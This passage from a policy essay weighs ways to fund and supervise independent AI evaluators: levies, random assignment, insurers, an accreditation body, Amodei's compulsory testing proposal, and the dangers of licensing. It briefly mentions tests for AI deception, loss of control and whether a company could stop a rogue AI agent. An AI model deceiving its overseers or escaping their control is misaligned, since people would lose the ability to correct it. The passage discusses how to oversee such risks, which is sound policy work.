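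A small levy on AI developers could fund independent evaluators. At 0.1% of revenue, it would raise $100 million a year from developers with combined revenue of $100 billion, which is more than the total commitments METR reported in August. Unlike Stiftung Warentest's endowment, a levy would need no large payment at the start. It would have to be compulsory, because a company that paid voluntarily could stop after a bad report.

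Some kinds of AI evaluation would be harder to repeat than others. A second tester can easily rerun a sample of benchmark questions if the developer keeps the same model available. But METR's conclusion that a company could probably stop a rogue AI agent is a judgement, and another qualified team might reach a different one in good faith. Evaluators could not be paid for accuracy in such a case until someone knew which team was right.

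There are also too few evaluators for a real lottery. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, many of them for governments. Evaluators also specialise. SecureBio studies biological risks, so it would make no sense to pick it at random to test for deception. An assigning body would have to draw from a separate list for each subject, and some lists might contain only two names. It could begin by assigning organisations in pairs, so that a newer one could learn from an experienced one.

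Gujarat could also compel its factories to accept an audit. An AI developer that gives access voluntarily can refuse an evaluator for good reasons, such as poor security, or for bad ones. The Illinois law requires annual audits of large developers but lets them hire the auditor themselves. A better law would let a developer object to one assigned evaluator by giving reasons, which an independent body could reject.

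Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, so there is probably less room for improvement than there was in Gujarat. An evaluator that wants another contract is more likely to phrase a criticism gently, pick an easier question or accept a redaction without objecting. Random assignment should reduce these temptations, but measuring by how much would be difficult.

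### Insurers and business customers as payers

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer that covered a developer against lawsuits would want an honest evaluator, whereas the developer might prefer a cheap and friendly one. The insurer could also charge less if the developer fixed the problems the evaluator found.

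However, insurers care mainly about losses they would have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, an accident that costs society $100 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs $1 billion. Insurers would therefore be better suited to funding tests of ordinary failures, such as harmful medical advice, than tests of catastrophic risks. They may also exclude AI from their policies altogether, which is why the paper asks governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow.

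Hospitals, banks and other business customers have a more direct interest in whether a model works. They could share the cost of an evaluation, as readers did for Consumers Union's tests. But any customer that refused to pay would still benefit once the results were public. To prevent this, the paying customers would have to sell the results privately, which would help the public less, or persuade a regulator to make everyone contribute.

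### An official body to supervise the evaluators

After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest different levels of accreditation and separate qualifications for specialised subjects.

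Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and other organisations that could gain work or influence under such a system. This is a reason to look closely at any accreditation rule that established organisations could meet easily but new ones could not. The authors' affiliations don't make the proposal wrong, and few other people know the field well.

Anthropic has also called for compulsory outside testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares powerful AI models to aeroplanes, which need government approval before carrying passengers. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could increase those dangers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

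Amodei would accept either a government agency as the tester or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He calls the second option "regulatory markets". His outline leaves open who would choose and pay the private tester. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a version in which companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator but can choose which one. This arrangement would preserve the weakness of Gujarat's old system unless the government checked the private regulators' work often and removed the lenient ones.

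A government agency would not have to compete for clients. But it would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay far more, and the politicians who oversee it might interfere. Amodei recognises the danger of interference and wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It might help if one body assigned the evaluators and another decided what to do about their findings.

### The case against licensing evaluators

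A licence can keep out incompetent testers. NSS Labs, for example, rated a security product that was wrongly configured, and its customers had no easy way to know. A licence can also give a developer some assurance that the testers it lets into its offices will protect its secrets.

Licensing evaluators is risky because whoever grants a licence can also take it away. The Federal Trade Commission restricted advertising agencies' use of NewsGuard's ratings without showing that any rating was wrong. If NewsGuard had needed a federal licence to publish them, officials who disliked its work could have taken the simpler step of revoking it. An AI evaluator that needed a licence might avoid criticising a model that the government had just bought, or one whose developer had friends in the administration.

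Licensing can also protect established firms from better competitors. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognise certain credit rating agencies, whose ratings banks and brokers could then use to meet official rules. By 2002, mergers and a slow approval process had left only three recognised agencies, all paid mainly by the companies whose debt they rated. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, lowered its rating of Enron before the three recognised agencies did. It applied for recognition in 1998 and received it in 2007.

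A government could reasonably use licences to decide which evaluators' reports count towards a legal requirement, while leaving everyone else free to test public models and publish the results. Requiring everyone to get permission before publishing a benchmark would be much worse, and in the United States it would probably violate the First Amendment. Brundage and colleagues' accreditation scheme need not require such permission, because it concerns audits that use a company's private information.

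### How official auditors could push out unofficial critics

Even without a ban, official audits could make it harder for evaluators that nobody appointed to do their work. A developer could respond to an embarrassing result by saying that its model had passed the official audit, even if the audit covered biological weapons and the critic tested medical advice. It could also refuse to give researchers special access because it already had an auditor. Donors might decide that the problem was solved and fund something else.

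This would be a serious loss because unofficial critics often ask questions that no official programme covers. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had no authority to audit face analysis software, and a company or regulator writing audit criteria in 2016 might well have left out skin type.

Brundage and colleagues accept that evaluations based on public access are important and easier to expand than those that need confidential information. They also recommend safe harbors for good-faith research if the researchers follow established practices. That condition should be easy for a small team to meet, because requiring official accreditation would limit the safe harbor to the evaluators who need it least.

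A levy could support outside evaluators directly by reserving, say, a tenth of its money for tests that no developer or regulator had requested. A panel with no AI company employees could award the grants. If the levy raised $100 million a year, that would be $10 million a year, enough for dozens of small projects. Official auditors could also be required to investigate credible findings from outsiders and explain publicly if they reached a different result.
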